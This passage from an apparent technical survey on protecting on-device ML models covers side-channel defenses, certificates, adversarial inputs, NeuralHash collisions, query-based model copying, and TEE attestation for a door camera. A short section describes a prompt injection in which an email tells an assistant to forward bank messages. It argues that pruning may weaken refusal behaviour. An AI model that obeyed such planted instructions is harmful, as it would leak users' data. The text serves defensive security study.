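Masking splits each secret value into random parts. To multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 3, a chip might split the weight into 25 and −18. It multiplies each part by 3 to get 75 and −54, which add up to 21. The chip picks new parts every time, so the signal from one part alone does not reveal the weight.

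The chip has to mask every step that handles the secret, including transfers to memory. ReLU is hard to mask because the chip must determine whether a total is negative without putting its parts together. Oesch and colleagues cite masked designs whose area-delay product, the circuit's size multiplied by the time it takes, is 4.7 to 5.4 times the original. A masked circuit twice as large as the original would therefore take about 2.4 to 2.7 times as long. An attacker may still succeed by combining the signals from all the parts.

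Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip multiplies the weights in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight produced which part of the signal. Nine weights can come in 362,880 different orders. However, the shuffling itself can leak the order. Oesch and colleagues cite BlackJack and a later attack, both of which recovered it from traces, so the circuit that chooses the order needs protection too.

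*PermuteV* (2025) builds shuffling into a processor core. In testing, an attacker who had to rely on earlier guesses recovered only the first weight. Shuffling more operations together improves security but makes the chip larger. Shuffling cannot hide the final total, which is the same in any order.

*BarraCUDA* suggests a simpler change for 16-bit models. A layer normally adds a secret number called a bias after the multiplications. If the chip starts the running total with the bias instead of zero, the attacker must guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. Metal shielding would keep signals from reaching an antenna across the room, but someone who buys the device can remove the shielding.

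#### Rescaling and reordering the weights

A device can also change its weights regularly without changing the model's answers. Oesch and colleagues describe how this works for a layer that uses ReLU, followed by another layer:

```
Original:     h = ReLU(Wx + b)      z = Vh + c
Transformed:  W' = DPW      b' = DPb      V' = VPᵀD⁻¹
```

P changes the order of the first layer's outputs, and D multiplies each output by a positive number. The second layer's new weights, V', reverse both changes, so z stays the same. The scaling can be reversed because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

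For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 and by 1, and the next layer multiplies those results by 4 and 5 and adds them. An input of 3 gives 6 and 3, then 24 + 15 = 39. The device could swap the two outputs and scale them by 10 and 0.5, so the first layer's weights become 10 and 1 and the second layer's become 0.5 and 8. The same input now gives 30 and 3, then 15 + 24 = 39.

If the device chooses new values for every image, an attacker can no longer average many measurements of the same weights. This takes time and memory, so a maker may prefer to change the values only at start-up. A camera that restarts once a day and processes 10 images a second would then produce 864,000 traces with each set of weights, more than the average attack in *Kraken* needed. An attacker who recovered a complete set could use it unchanged, as with an obfuscated model.

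The method has other limits:

- Scaling never changes whether a value is positive or negative, so those patterns can still leak.
- It does not work with some common alternatives to ReLU, including GELU and sigmoid.
- Quantization and rounding can make the two versions give slightly different answers.
- The weights' hash keeps changing, so the device cannot simply compare it with the hash in the signed manifest.

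Oesch and colleagues present it as an idea to test and leave open whether it adds anything to masking and shuffling.

### Reading a security certificate

Few device makers can run all these tests themselves, so many rely on certificates from a chip's supplier. Two common schemes are SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms) and PSA Certified. In both, the supplier states which security functions its product has, and evaluators check those functions to a chosen depth.

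PSA Certified concentrates on the root of trust and the functions that depend on it, such as start-up checks, key storage and attestation. At Level 1, a laboratory reviews the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. Level 2 adds testing against software attacks, and Level 3 adds testing against physical attacks such as side channels and fault injection. SESIP has five levels, from the supplier's own assessment to tests that assume a highly capable attacker. A SESIP supplier chooses which functions the evaluation covers, so a reader should check that it includes resistance to physical attack.

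The level is therefore only part of the information in a certificate. The table uses made-up details to show how the camera maker might read a certificate for its main chip.

| What to check | What the certificate says | What it means for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Main processor with firmware 2.1 | Firmware 2.2 may need another evaluation |
| Functions tested | Verified boot and key storage | The accelerator's calculations are not covered |
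| Attacker | Someone with physical access and limited equipment | The key has some tested protection from a buyer |
| Conditions | The device maker disables the debugging connection | The certificate does not apply if the maker forgets |
| Date | March 2024 | Newer attacks were not part of the test |

A product can be certified at a high level even if the certificate covers little of the device. Android's pKVM has a SESIP Level 5 certificate, but it covers only the hypervisor. The attacks a threat model excludes can matter even more. When Ledger reported an earlier fault injection attack on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 chip, MediaTek replied that such attacks were outside the chip's intended threat model, according to Android Authority.

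A certificate like the one in the table could support the camera maker's claim that a buyer cannot extract the model's decryption key, but not the claim about the weights. To support the second claim, the maker needs a laboratory to measure the finished camera while it runs the actual model on its accelerator, under the same limits on traces, time and equipment as the claim.

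## Handling adversarial inputs and copying by query

Suppose the security camera passes every test described so far. Its maker has signed and encrypted the model, the model runs in isolated hardware, and a buyer with measuring equipment learns nothing about the weights. The camera still gives an answer for every image it receives. An attacker can look for an adversarial input, which is an input altered to produce a wrong answer, or collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

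### How a small change can reverse an answer

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the input to increase the loss:

```
maximize  L(f(x + δ), y)    subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, f is the model and L is the loss. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the input, and ε limits its size so that people are unlikely to notice it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimizes the loss for that answer instead.

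The simplest example is a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it reports that a person is present whenever the total is above zero, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.05. The best way to hide a person is to lower every input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raise every input with a negative weight by the same amount.

| Weight | Original input | Altered input |
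|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| −3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | **0.20 (person)** | **−0.15 (no person)** |

Each change is small, but they all push the total in the same direction, so together they move it by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 0.35.

A real image has many more inputs for an attacker to change, about 1.2 million in a 640 by 640 color photo. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary digital photo is roughly 0.004. If every weight were 0.001 or −0.001, changing each input by 0.004 could move the total by about 4.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.005.

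In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the attacker calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to each input. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, makes a small change that increases the loss, trims the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats.

### What an attacker gains from having the model

Someone with a copy of the model can calculate exact gradients and test as many altered images as they like without anyone noticing. Oesch and colleagues point out that if a whole fleet runs the same model, an adversarial input made with one stolen copy works on every device. Giving each device a different model might limit this.

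An attacker without the model can craft adversarial inputs on a surrogate trained for the same task. These inputs often transfer to the target model, even if the architectures differ, but they usually work less well on it.

Attackers once seemed to need surrogates for models in phone formats, because a runtime such as TensorFlow Lite can run a model but cannot calculate its gradients. Many developers start from a public pretrained model, and Huang and Chen (2022) exploited this in *Smart App Attack*. They extracted models from Android apps, identified the public model behind each one, and trained a similar surrogate from it.

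The attack worked on 38 of 53 apps. A skin-cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered melanoma images, and in one example it told the user the skin was healthy. A traffic-sign app misclassified 38 of 50 altered stop signs. Where the attack failed, some apps had no readable list of labels, and for rare tasks there was too little public data to train a good surrogate, so the failures do not necessarily show that those models were more robust.

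#### Recovering the gradients

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes REOM, a tool that converts a .tflite model into a form that supports gradients, replacing operations that exist only in the phone version, so that attackers don't need a surrogate. Existing converters handled 16 of 244 models from Android apps, while REOM handled 226.

The team then attacked nine image classifiers, using both the converted model and a surrogate. The table shows how often the attacks changed a correct answer for three of the classifiers. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

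| Model and method | Size 0.01 | Size 0.1 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects, converted model | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| General objects, surrogate | 4.6% | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Birds, converted model | 56.0% | 68.0% | 99.5% |
| Birds, surrogate | 1.3% | 4.5% | 27.7% |
| Skin cancer, converted model | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Skin cancer, surrogate | 0% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

According to the paper's summary, REOM raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller, but those figures come only from the general-object model. With the smallest changes, the attack on the skin-cancer model almost always failed. Having the model helped the attacker in every case, but the benefit varied greatly.

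The 3% for the skin-cancer surrogate does not necessarily contradict Huang and Chen's 94%, because the two teams attacked different models, built their surrogates differently and used different limits on the changes.

### NeuralHash, from extraction to collision

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. It relied on NeuralHash, a small neural network on the device that turns each photo into a 96-bit number. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this number should stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the photo.

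MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that on August 18, a developer published a working copy of NeuralHash extracted from iOS 14.3. Hours later, someone else announced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, according to a news report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021).

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily an attacker could use gradients to give an image the same NeuralHash value as a chosen target. In its last step, NeuralHash calculates 96 numbers and records a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for each negative one. The attack adjusts the image's pixels until all 96 signs match the target's, while a penalty discourages visible changes. It succeeded for 90.81% of 10,000 images, after about 1,190 steps on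 average, though some of the altered images had visible patches of color.

A collision alone would not have led to a false accusation. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that the system would act only after 30 matches. A second, secret algorithm would then check the images on Apple's servers before a human reviewed them. 9to5Mac quotes Apple as saying it chose the second algorithm to reject images altered to cause a match. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. Apple later withdrew the plan, so these checks were never tested against real attackers.

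Keeping the network secret would not have solved every problem. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found collisions between unaltered photos of different people after hashing only about 65,000 images. An ideal 96-bit hash should require about 281 trillion. Their method requires the ability to run NeuralHash, but not knowledge of how it works. They report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices and that Apple reproduced their results.

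### When attackers control the input

Attackers seldom control the photos in an app like SkinLearn, but they can control what a camera in a public place records, or send pictures and messages to someone's phone. Sometimes the user is the attacker, for example when an impostor tries to pass the face check in a bank's app.

An attack through a camera has to keep working despite changes in distance, angle and light. In *ARMOR* (2026), the attacker had the detector's training data and pretrained model, and used a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from a camera above. The undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01. The patch still worked in a motion-blur test, done with palm-sized toy cars for safety, where the confidence was 0.11.

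*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car. The camouflage fooled three groups of models 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in a driving simulator. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones.

*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes an attack that displays a pattern on a phone screen to prevent a face-recognition camera from identifying someone. The attacker prepares the pattern using surrogate models and doesn't need access to the camera's own model. Displaying the pattern on a screen avoids the careful color matching that printing requires.

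Complete products can be harder to fool than the models inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems for cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location once they detect it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker would have to prevent every correct reading as the car approaches.

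### Copying a model from its answers

In copying by query, the attacker sends inputs to the model, records its outputs and trains a surrogate model on these pairs. This works even if the weights never leave the TEE. The surrogate can replace the original in a competing product or help the attacker create adversarial inputs.

A cloud service that allows 1,000 queries a day would take 50 days to answer 50,000. A local model that has no such limit and answers 30 queries a second would take about 28 minutes. An attacker who can only submit queries by pointing the device's camera at a screen may need longer, but the screen can change pictures automatically.

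Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers added code to Android apps to collect the models' inputs and outputs, then trained surrogate models on them. Adversarial inputs made with these surrogates succeeded 66.60% of the time on average across ten apps. That figure measures how well the attacks transferred, not whether the surrogates were good enough to replace the originals.

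#### Labels and confidence scores

How much the attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the answer. If the model in the four-input example displays its total, the attacker can set the first input to 1 and the others to 0, and the total will be the first weight, 2. Three more queries reveal the other three weights exactly.

If the model outputs only "person" or "no person", the attacker has to search for the point where the label changes. Each query can halve the remaining range, so locating one such point to within a thousandth of the starting range takes about 10 queries. After finding several of these points, the attacker can work out the relative sizes of the weights, which is enough to reproduce the model's labels.

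Real models are more complicated, but the same difference applies. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.95 to 0.91 can tell that a change is helping, whereas the label may stay the same. Hiding the scores makes attacks slower, though some attacks need only labels. One such attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it closer to the original.

A maker can also slightly alter the model's confidence scores. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe Penetralium, which does this after part of the model has run in a TEE, mainly to protect the privacy of training data. Whether hiding or altering scores is acceptable depends on who uses them. A label alone is enough for a parcel camera, but a health worker may need to know that a diagnosis is uncertain. An app could show "low", "medium" or "high" confidence instead of an exact number.

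#### Limiting queries inside the TEE

A query counter in ordinary app code offers little protection, because someone who controls the phone can reset it. A stronger design would put the counter in the TEE and store its value where an attacker cannot restore an old copy, as with a rollback counter. The TEE would also have to hold a part of the model that the rest is useless without, or the attacker could run the model and bypass the counter.

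A daily limit suits apps that people use occasionally. If a skin app allowed 20 photos a day, collecting 50,000 answers would take almost seven years on one phone and about eight months on ten. The security camera has to process 10 images a second, so it would reach 50,000 in 83 minutes of normal use. No daily limit that left the camera usable would stop the buyer from collecting enough answers to imitate the model, so the maker's claim does not cover this kind of copying.

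Even the skin app's limit of 20 queries a day might not stop an attacker from finding one adversarial input. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite GenDroid, an attack that needed an average of 77 queries to fool an Android malware detector. At the app's limit, that would take four days. Attacks on images may need more queries, but the maker should not assume that a limit chosen to prevent copying will also prevent adversarial attacks.

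### Prompt injection on a phone

Language models can also give wrong answers because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as information. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's bank messages. The request and the email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model may follow the attacker's instruction. Running the model in a TEE doesn't prevent this, because the email is a normal input.

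In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that shrinking a model to fit on a device can make it more vulnerable. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. These may include weights that help the model refuse harmful requests, since those matter little for ordinary text. Pruning can also weaken the parts of the model that connect distant words, so that a malicious instruction near the end of a long message has more influence than the rules at the beginning.

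This argument explains how injection could become easier, but it doesn't establish how often injection works on real phones. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues found that research on phone AI security had concentrated on images and left language models largely unexamined. It recommends tracking where text came from and limiting an assistant's permissions to the task the user requested. An assistant asked only to summarize an email could not then send one, even if the injection succeeded.

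### Training a model to resist altered inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs:

```
minimize over the weights:   average of  [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ]    with  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Adversarial training finds the worst change to each training example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. This happens before release, and the finished model is no larger or slower on the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that an earlier survey described the method as practical even for microcontrollers that lack the resources for masking or obfuscation.

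A small model has less capacity to learn both ordinary and altered images, so the developer needs to check whether adversarial training has reduced its accuracy on ordinary ones. This training also prepares the model mainly for the kinds and sizes of change the developer used. A model trained on faint changes across a whole image may still fail when someone adds a bright patch.

In the car-roof test, *ARMOR*'s robust training kept the detector's confidence at 0.75, compared with 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning. With motion blur, the figures were 0.59 and 0.23. These results are encouraging for drones, but the physical tests covered only a few cars and one kind of attack.

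Quantization can make a weak model look robust. A tiny change to an input often leaves the rounded numbers inside the model unchanged, so the model's gradient is zero almost everywhere and a simple gradient attack finds no adversarial input. An attacker can still create one with a full-precision version of the model and use it against the quantized version, so the developer should test the model this way too.

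Huang and Chen suggest another defense, in which several models built from different pretrained models vote on the answer. An image that fools one may not fool the others. But three models the size of the camera's 29 MB classifier would need about 87 MB and three times the computation per image.

### Checking the answer before acting on it

One defense outside the model is to connect the camera's image sensor directly to the isolated environment, which the household's claim already requires. This also prevents malware from replacing the camera's images with altered files. An attacker then has to put something in front of the lens, which is harder but still possible, as the patch and phone-screen attacks show.

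A second sensor can help if it measures something different. Clothing that hides a person from an image model may not hide their body heat, so a security camera could record an alert when its heat sensor detects movement but the image model detects no one. Pets and warm air would cause false alarms, so the maker would have to decide how many its customers will tolerate.

The right response to a suspicious input depends on which error would do more harm. A door lock can refuse to open when a face scan looks wrong and ask for a code instead. Rejecting the image does not work for a camera searching a crowd for a wanted person, because it lets someone who is trying to avoid identification succeed. The camera should send such images to an operator.

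Human checks suit actions that are rare and have serious consequences best, such as calling the police or sending money. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists human review as a way to deal with collisions in systems like NeuralHash. But reviewers have limited time, and a researcher quoted by MacRumors in 2021 pointed out that attackers could still flood Apple's reviewers with meaningless images until the company found a way to filter them out.

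## Joining hardware trust to packaging, and why the two are built apart

Even on a phone with a sound TEE, an app may decrypt its signed and encrypted model in ordinary memory. To protect the model in use, someone has to build a step that checks the TEE and then delivers the model's key to it. The cryptography for this is well understood, but the step is harder to build because it spans the work of two companies.

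### Why the two halves have different makers

On phones, the device maker controls what runs in the TEE. Beniamini, of Google's Project Zero security team, wrote in 2017 that the TEE's operating system was proprietary, came with the phone and depended on the phone's early start-up code. Its uses included protecting fingerprints, payment data, encryption keys and copy-protected video. A model developer has the weights and can publish through the app store, but has no signing key that the TEE accepts.

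Device makers also have reason to be careful about what they sign, because a program signed once could remain a risk for the life of the phone. Beniamini checked more than 45 firmware images for phones with Qualcomm's TEE, from makers including Google, Samsung, LG and Motorola. In all but one image, every trusted application had version number 0, so the phones could not refuse an old version with a known flaw. This risk probably makes device makers reluctant to sign large inference programs from outside developers, though Beniamini does not say so.

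In RFC 9334, the IETF's attestation document, Birkholz and colleagues describe an outside server called a Trusted Application Manager, which checks a device's attestation report and then installs, updates or removes programs in its TEE. A developer could deliver protected inference code this way, but only to devices whose makers had set them up to accept commands from that server.

The variety of hardware makes it hard to join software packaging to hardware trust. Moon and colleagues point out that chip makers write accelerator drivers for mainstream systems such as Android, and that these drivers do not run on the specialized operating systems inside TrustZone, which also differ from one another. A protection tool that supports four model formats and five kinds of isolated hardware has up to 20 combinations to test, and each new kind of hardware adds up to four more.

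Researchers and standards bodies both tend to treat model security and device security separately. Oesch and colleagues observe that AI security research concentrates on training data and algorithms and pays little attention to the device, while embedded security concentrates on firmware, keys and communication. RFC 9334 leaves the contents of an attestation report open, so a device can follow it without reporting which model it runs. The OpenSSF signature format covers a model's files but not the device that loads them. Sharif (2026), who proposes a new standard in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, complains that existing measures each cover only one stage of a model's lifecycle. Separate standards probably both cause and reflect this split, though it is hard to tell.

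Hardware trust and software packaging also have different customers. People who buy a phone want it to protect their fingerprints and payments, but gain nothing when it hides a developer's weights from them. Tesla and Apple both control their whole product, so either could join the two. Tesla's Autopilot computer decrypts model weights only in protected memory. Apple designs its own chips and operating systems, but anyone can read the weights of many of its built-in models. These two cases suggest that a company also needs a reason to join them, though neither company has explained its choice in these terms.

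### How little the industry has adopted

Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TEE-based designs for protecting models "have not seen adoption in practice". Their evidence is indirect. They cite surveys of Android apps, including the one by Sun and colleagues, which counted unencrypted models but not models running in TEEs. They were also proposing a replacement for the designs they criticized.

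A year later, however, Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey. Protecting many different models requires support from formats, runtimes, libraries of operations and each processor's isolation features. They found that phones still lack a widely adopted system that handles all this without extra work for the app developer. Google's AISeal may eventually provide one on Android. None of these sources gives the share of products that run a model in a TEE, and they cover phones more than cameras or cars.

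### The case for keeping them apart

This division can keep the trusted code small and reusable. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of protecting a model on a small microcontroller. Putting all the inference code in the TEE meant trusting 34,865 lines. The paper's own design left that code outside the TEE and needed only 1,523 trusted lines, about 4% as many. Those lines stay the same whatever the model or sensor, so an evaluator can examine them once and a device maker can reuse them.

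The smaller figure matters because a TEE usually holds other secrets. On the kind of chip Kiri and colleagues used, a flaw in inference code inside the TEE could also expose stored keys and the software-update system. The parser bugs in llama.cpp would have been far more serious inside the TEE than in an ordinary app. Moon and colleagues object on related grounds to designs that add accelerator code to the secure monitor, because every user of the device then has to trust that code.

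Separate development also lets a publisher release a new model every week without having a laboratory recertify the chip. These are good reasons to keep large, fast-changing inference code away from a device's most sensitive keys. Hardware trust and packaging can still be connected, though, with only a small, stable interface for checking the device and handing over a key.

### Releasing a model's key to a door camera

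Suppose an apartment building has a camera that recognizes residents' faces and unlocks the front door. One company makes the chip, another makes the camera, and a third publishes the face-recognition model. The building's owner runs the system. The model turns a face into a list of numbers, and the camera compares that list with the ones stored for residents. If it finds a close match, it sends a message to a door controller inside the building.

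Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends two checks before a publisher releases anything sensitive to such a device. The publisher uses attestation to decide whether to trust the device and the software running on it, and a signed record of origin to decide whether to trust the model and other files the device will load. The post is design advice and reports no tests, but its reason for requiring both checks is sound, since an approved camera can load a poisoned model and a hacked camera can run a genuine one.

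The join could work like this:

1. The publisher encrypts the model with a new key, signs a manifest of the encrypted files and uploads the package. The key stays on the publisher's server.
2. The camera downloads the package to its ordinary storage.
3. Code in the camera's TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public key in an attestation report, along with the server's nonce and the measurements from start-up.
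4. A verifier checks the report, and the server applies the publisher's policy. The policy might require firmware release 9 or later, a closed debugging connection and a paid license.
5. The server encrypts the model's key with the TEE's public key and sends it to the camera.
6. The TEE recovers the model's key, copies the package into protected memory, checks its signature and version, and decrypts the weights.
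7. The camera takes a picture, its software crops and resizes the face, and the model runs.
8. The TEE returns the result, and the camera tells the door controller whether to unlock.

Birkholz and colleagues list protecting a machine-learning model, possibly from the customer, as a standard use of attestation. In their description, the server can send either the whole model, as Abdollahi and colleagues do, or only a key. Sending only the key is more convenient for a large fleet because any ordinary download service can distribute the encrypted model.

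The temporary public key in step 3 stops malware on the camera from obtaining the model's key by requesting a genuine report from the TEE and forwarding it to the server. The malware can still forward the report, but it cannot decrypt the server's reply.

For a similar reason, the policy check in step 4 runs on the publisher's server, where a buyer can't remove it. Huang and colleagues warn that when an app checks its own right to use a model, the check depends on code the attacker can study and change.

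#### Keeping three companies' records in step

The verifier needs the publisher's list of current models as well as the chip maker's and camera maker's records, and a delay in any of these can lock out honest customers. If the camera maker ships release 10 on Monday and the publisher's verifier gets the new measurements on Friday, the server will refuse every updated camera that asks for a key in between. Accepting unknown releases would prevent this but also let in altered firmware. The need for this routine coordination is probably another reason companies avoid joining hardware trust to packaging.

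Microsoft would extend the checks to the computers that build the model and firmware. A signature shows who released a file, but not whether an intruder had already taken over the machine that produced it. The build machine would therefore also produce evidence about its own software, which the verifier would evaluate before accepting the file. This would add to the publisher's burden, since it would also have to run its build system on hardware that supports attestation.

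#### After the first release

A door has to open even when the internet is down, so the camera cannot rely on fetching a key every time it starts. In Moon and colleagues' design, the isolated environment receives the model once, encrypts it with its own secret and saves it on the device, so the camera can start later without contacting the publisher.

The publisher then loses the chance to check the camera again. Microsoft recommends treating each release as a renewable lease, which ends when the device can no longer show that it is in an approved state. With a seven-day lease, the door camera would keep working through a weekend outage. But if the publisher stopped accepting its firmware the day after a renewal, the camera could still use the model for six more days. The TEE also needs a clock that the main operating system cannot set back.

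### One report for a device with several processors

The door camera may have a separate accelerator chip with its own firmware. RFC 9334 calls something like this a composite device, meaning that a verifier has to judge several parts before it can trust the whole. Its example is a large network router with several processor cards. Each card produces evidence about itself, but only the main card, called the lead attester, can communicate with the verifier. The lead attester collects the other cards' evidence and sends it on with its own. In the door camera, the main processor would have this role.

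Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) note in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* that RFC 9334 is vague about whether each part signs its own evidence and whether the lead attester judges that evidence or only forwards it. The right choice depends on how the parts connect. If the main processor can read all of the accelerator's memory directly, it can measure the accelerator's firmware itself. If the accelerator controls access to its own memory, altered firmware could return a clean copy to the main processor, so the accelerator needs its own checked start-up and signing key.

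If a camera's main processor and accelerator sign separate reports, an attacker with two cameras could combine the processor's report from one with the accelerator's report from the other. Both reports would be genuine, even while the first camera sends its weights to an altered accelerator. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can pass the same nonce to both cameras. The verifier also needs proof that the two chips belong to the same device, such as the camera maker's record of which chips it installed together.

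Richardson and colleagues distinguish checking the parts from checking how they fit together, but their March 2026 draft still marks the link between separately signed reports as unspecified. The draft is a proposal by individuals, not an IETF standard. A camera maker that needs such a link today has to design its own or choose a chip with the accelerator built in.

An accelerator with approved firmware can still leak the model's weights if malware controls which memory the accelerator reads and writes. Microsoft therefore includes the accelerator's driver and memory access among the things a model owner has to trust.

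### What protects each hand-off

The table shows the door camera at each of the eight steps, assuming a common design in which the main operating system handles the camera's pictures and network messages.

| Hand-off | Protection | What is in plain form | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher to camera storage | Encryption and signature | File names and sizes | Anyone who controls the download server or the camera's operating system, but the TEE will reject the package |
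| Camera to key server | Signed report with a nonce | Measurements, which are not secret | Nobody without invalidating the signature, though malware can block the report |
| Key server to TEE | Encryption with the TEE's public key | Nothing | An intruder on the publisher's server |
| Storage to TEE memory | Signature and version checks | Weights, inside the TEE | Code in the TEE |
| TEE to accelerator | Limits on the accelerator's memory access | Weights and the face image | The accelerator's firmware |
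| Image sensor to model | None | The face image | Anyone with root access |
| TEE to door controller | None that malware on the camera cannot get around | The answer | Anyone with root access |

The publisher gets most of the benefit from this design. Its weights can stay secret at every hand-off even if the camera opens the door to a stranger. The building's owner cares mainly about the last two rows, which the key-release process does not help with.

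#### Changing what the model receives

Malware with root access can replace the camera's picture with a saved photo of a resident. The model then correctly recognizes the resident, and the door opens. The attestation report, which describes the software at start-up, does not reveal the attack.

Abdollahi and colleagues' design isolates the whole model but still has this weakness, because other software with enough privileges can overwrite the shared files that carry the model's input and output.

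Oesch and colleagues recommend that each device have an approved manifest covering its model, preprocessing, runtime, accelerator settings and permitted versions. Checking against the manifest would catch a permanent change to the cropping code, provided something trustworthy measures that code. It would not catch malware that alters the picture in memory.

The list of residents is easy to overlook. An attacker who adds their own face to it, or loosens the definition of a close match, doesn't need to alter the model or the picture. The publisher cannot sign this list in advance because it changes whenever someone moves in. The TEE could instead store it encrypted, accept only changes signed by the building manager, and use a counter to detect an old copy.

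#### Checking a file and then using another

Malware can also swap the package after the check if the TEE checks it in ordinary memory and only then copies it into protected memory. Copying the package into protected memory before checking it, as in step 6, prevents this.

A correct check at loading does little to guarantee later answers because, as Oesch and colleagues point out, measuring the stored model does not prove that a later inference used it. The door camera could keep the approved model in storage, report its hash correctly, and run a different model that recognizes the attacker as a resident.

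#### Assuming that another part checks the signature

A working key release can give the impression that someone has already checked the package, and each company may assume that another one does the checking. The same failure has occurred in data-center software, where KServe loaded models whose signatures had not been checked.

An encrypted model still needs that signature check. Suppose every door camera receives the same model key, and a buyer extracts it from one of them. The buyer can then encrypt a different model with that key. The cameras will decrypt and run it unless they check for the publisher's signature, which the buyer can't produce without the signing key.

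#### Changing the answer

The simplest attack on the building may be to change the model's answer from "no match" to "match". An encrypted connection to the door controller does not prevent this if the main operating system encrypts the message, because malware there can change the answer first. The malware could also record a genuine "unlock" message and resend it later, unless the controller can recognize a repeat.

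Kiri and colleagues give more serious examples, such as a forged result from a car's pedestrian detector or a heart monitor. They present these as threats, not as attacks that have happened, so the examples don't show how often attackers try to forge results. The argument for protecting results is that forging them takes little effort once malware controls the device.

### Signing the answer along with the model

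Kiri and colleagues' system, VECODI, addresses the input, the model and the answer together. The developer puts the code that reads the sensor and the code that runs the model into a single function. A small trusted program in the microcontroller's TEE then supervises each run:

1. It checks the hashes of the function and the readable part of the model, locks the memory they occupy, and decrypts the private part of the model.
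2. It checks that the request carries an authorized user's signature and a new counter value, and that the user has not exceeded a limit set by the model's owner.
3. It switches off interrupts, so that no other software can run, and lets the function start.
4. The function reads the sensor and runs the model on what it has read.
5. The trusted program locks the memory again and erases temporary data. It then signs a record of the function, the model, the counter and the answer.

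Whoever receives the answer can check this record without seeing the picture. A door controller in a residents' building, for example, could confirm that the approved code read the camera and ran the approved model. The counter lets it reject an old "unlock" message.

VECODI connects hardware trust to packaging while keeping the advantages of separating them. The function runs outside the TEE's most privileged area, in ordinary memory that the trusted program temporarily closes to everything else. A bug in the function could therefore leak the model but should not expose the device's keys.

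#### What the proof costs

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a board with 256 KB of working memory, of which the TEE had 64 KB. Their image classifier took up 76 KB, so it would not have fit in the TEE.

| Part of one run | Time |
|---|---|
| Inference without VECODI | 1,160.93 ms |
| Supervision by the trusted program | 0.83 ms |
| Signing the record | 230.38 ms |

The paper's main overhead figure, 0.07%, excludes signing because the baseline design would also have to sign its answers. Compared with a camera that sends unsigned answers, the slowdown is about 20%. A faster processor would shorten both inference and signing.

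The team also tried to read the protected memory, change the function, replay a request, exceed the limit and substitute another model. The board blocked every attempt, but the team tested each type of attack only once and excluded side channels, fault injection and other physical attacks.

#### Limits for a door camera

VECODI would close several of the door camera's gaps, but not all of them:

- The proof shows that approved code read the sensor's connection, not that a real face was in front of the lens. Someone could hold up a photo or, with access to the wiring, replace the image sensor with a device that sends saved pictures.
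- With interrupts off, the prototype cannot respond to anything else for more than a second, including someone pressing the doorbell. Kiri and colleagues suggest a way to allow interrupts but have not built it into the system.
- The prototype encrypted only the model's last three layers. Zhang and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain from splits like this, so a publisher should use VECODI's option to encrypt the whole model.
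- The tests used only the main processor, so they do not settle how to include an accelerator.

VECODI also depends on a version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, so a door camera that runs Linux needs a different mechanism. A protected virtual machine could follow the same principle if it controlled the image sensor and signed the answers. The sensor's driver and the cropping code would have to move inside the virtual machine, adding to the code that everyone has to trust.

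### A chain of records from training to answer

Sharif's proposal approaches the problem from the packaging side. It defines a series of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before it:

1. The training record covers the documents used to train the model.
2. The weights record identifies the finished model.
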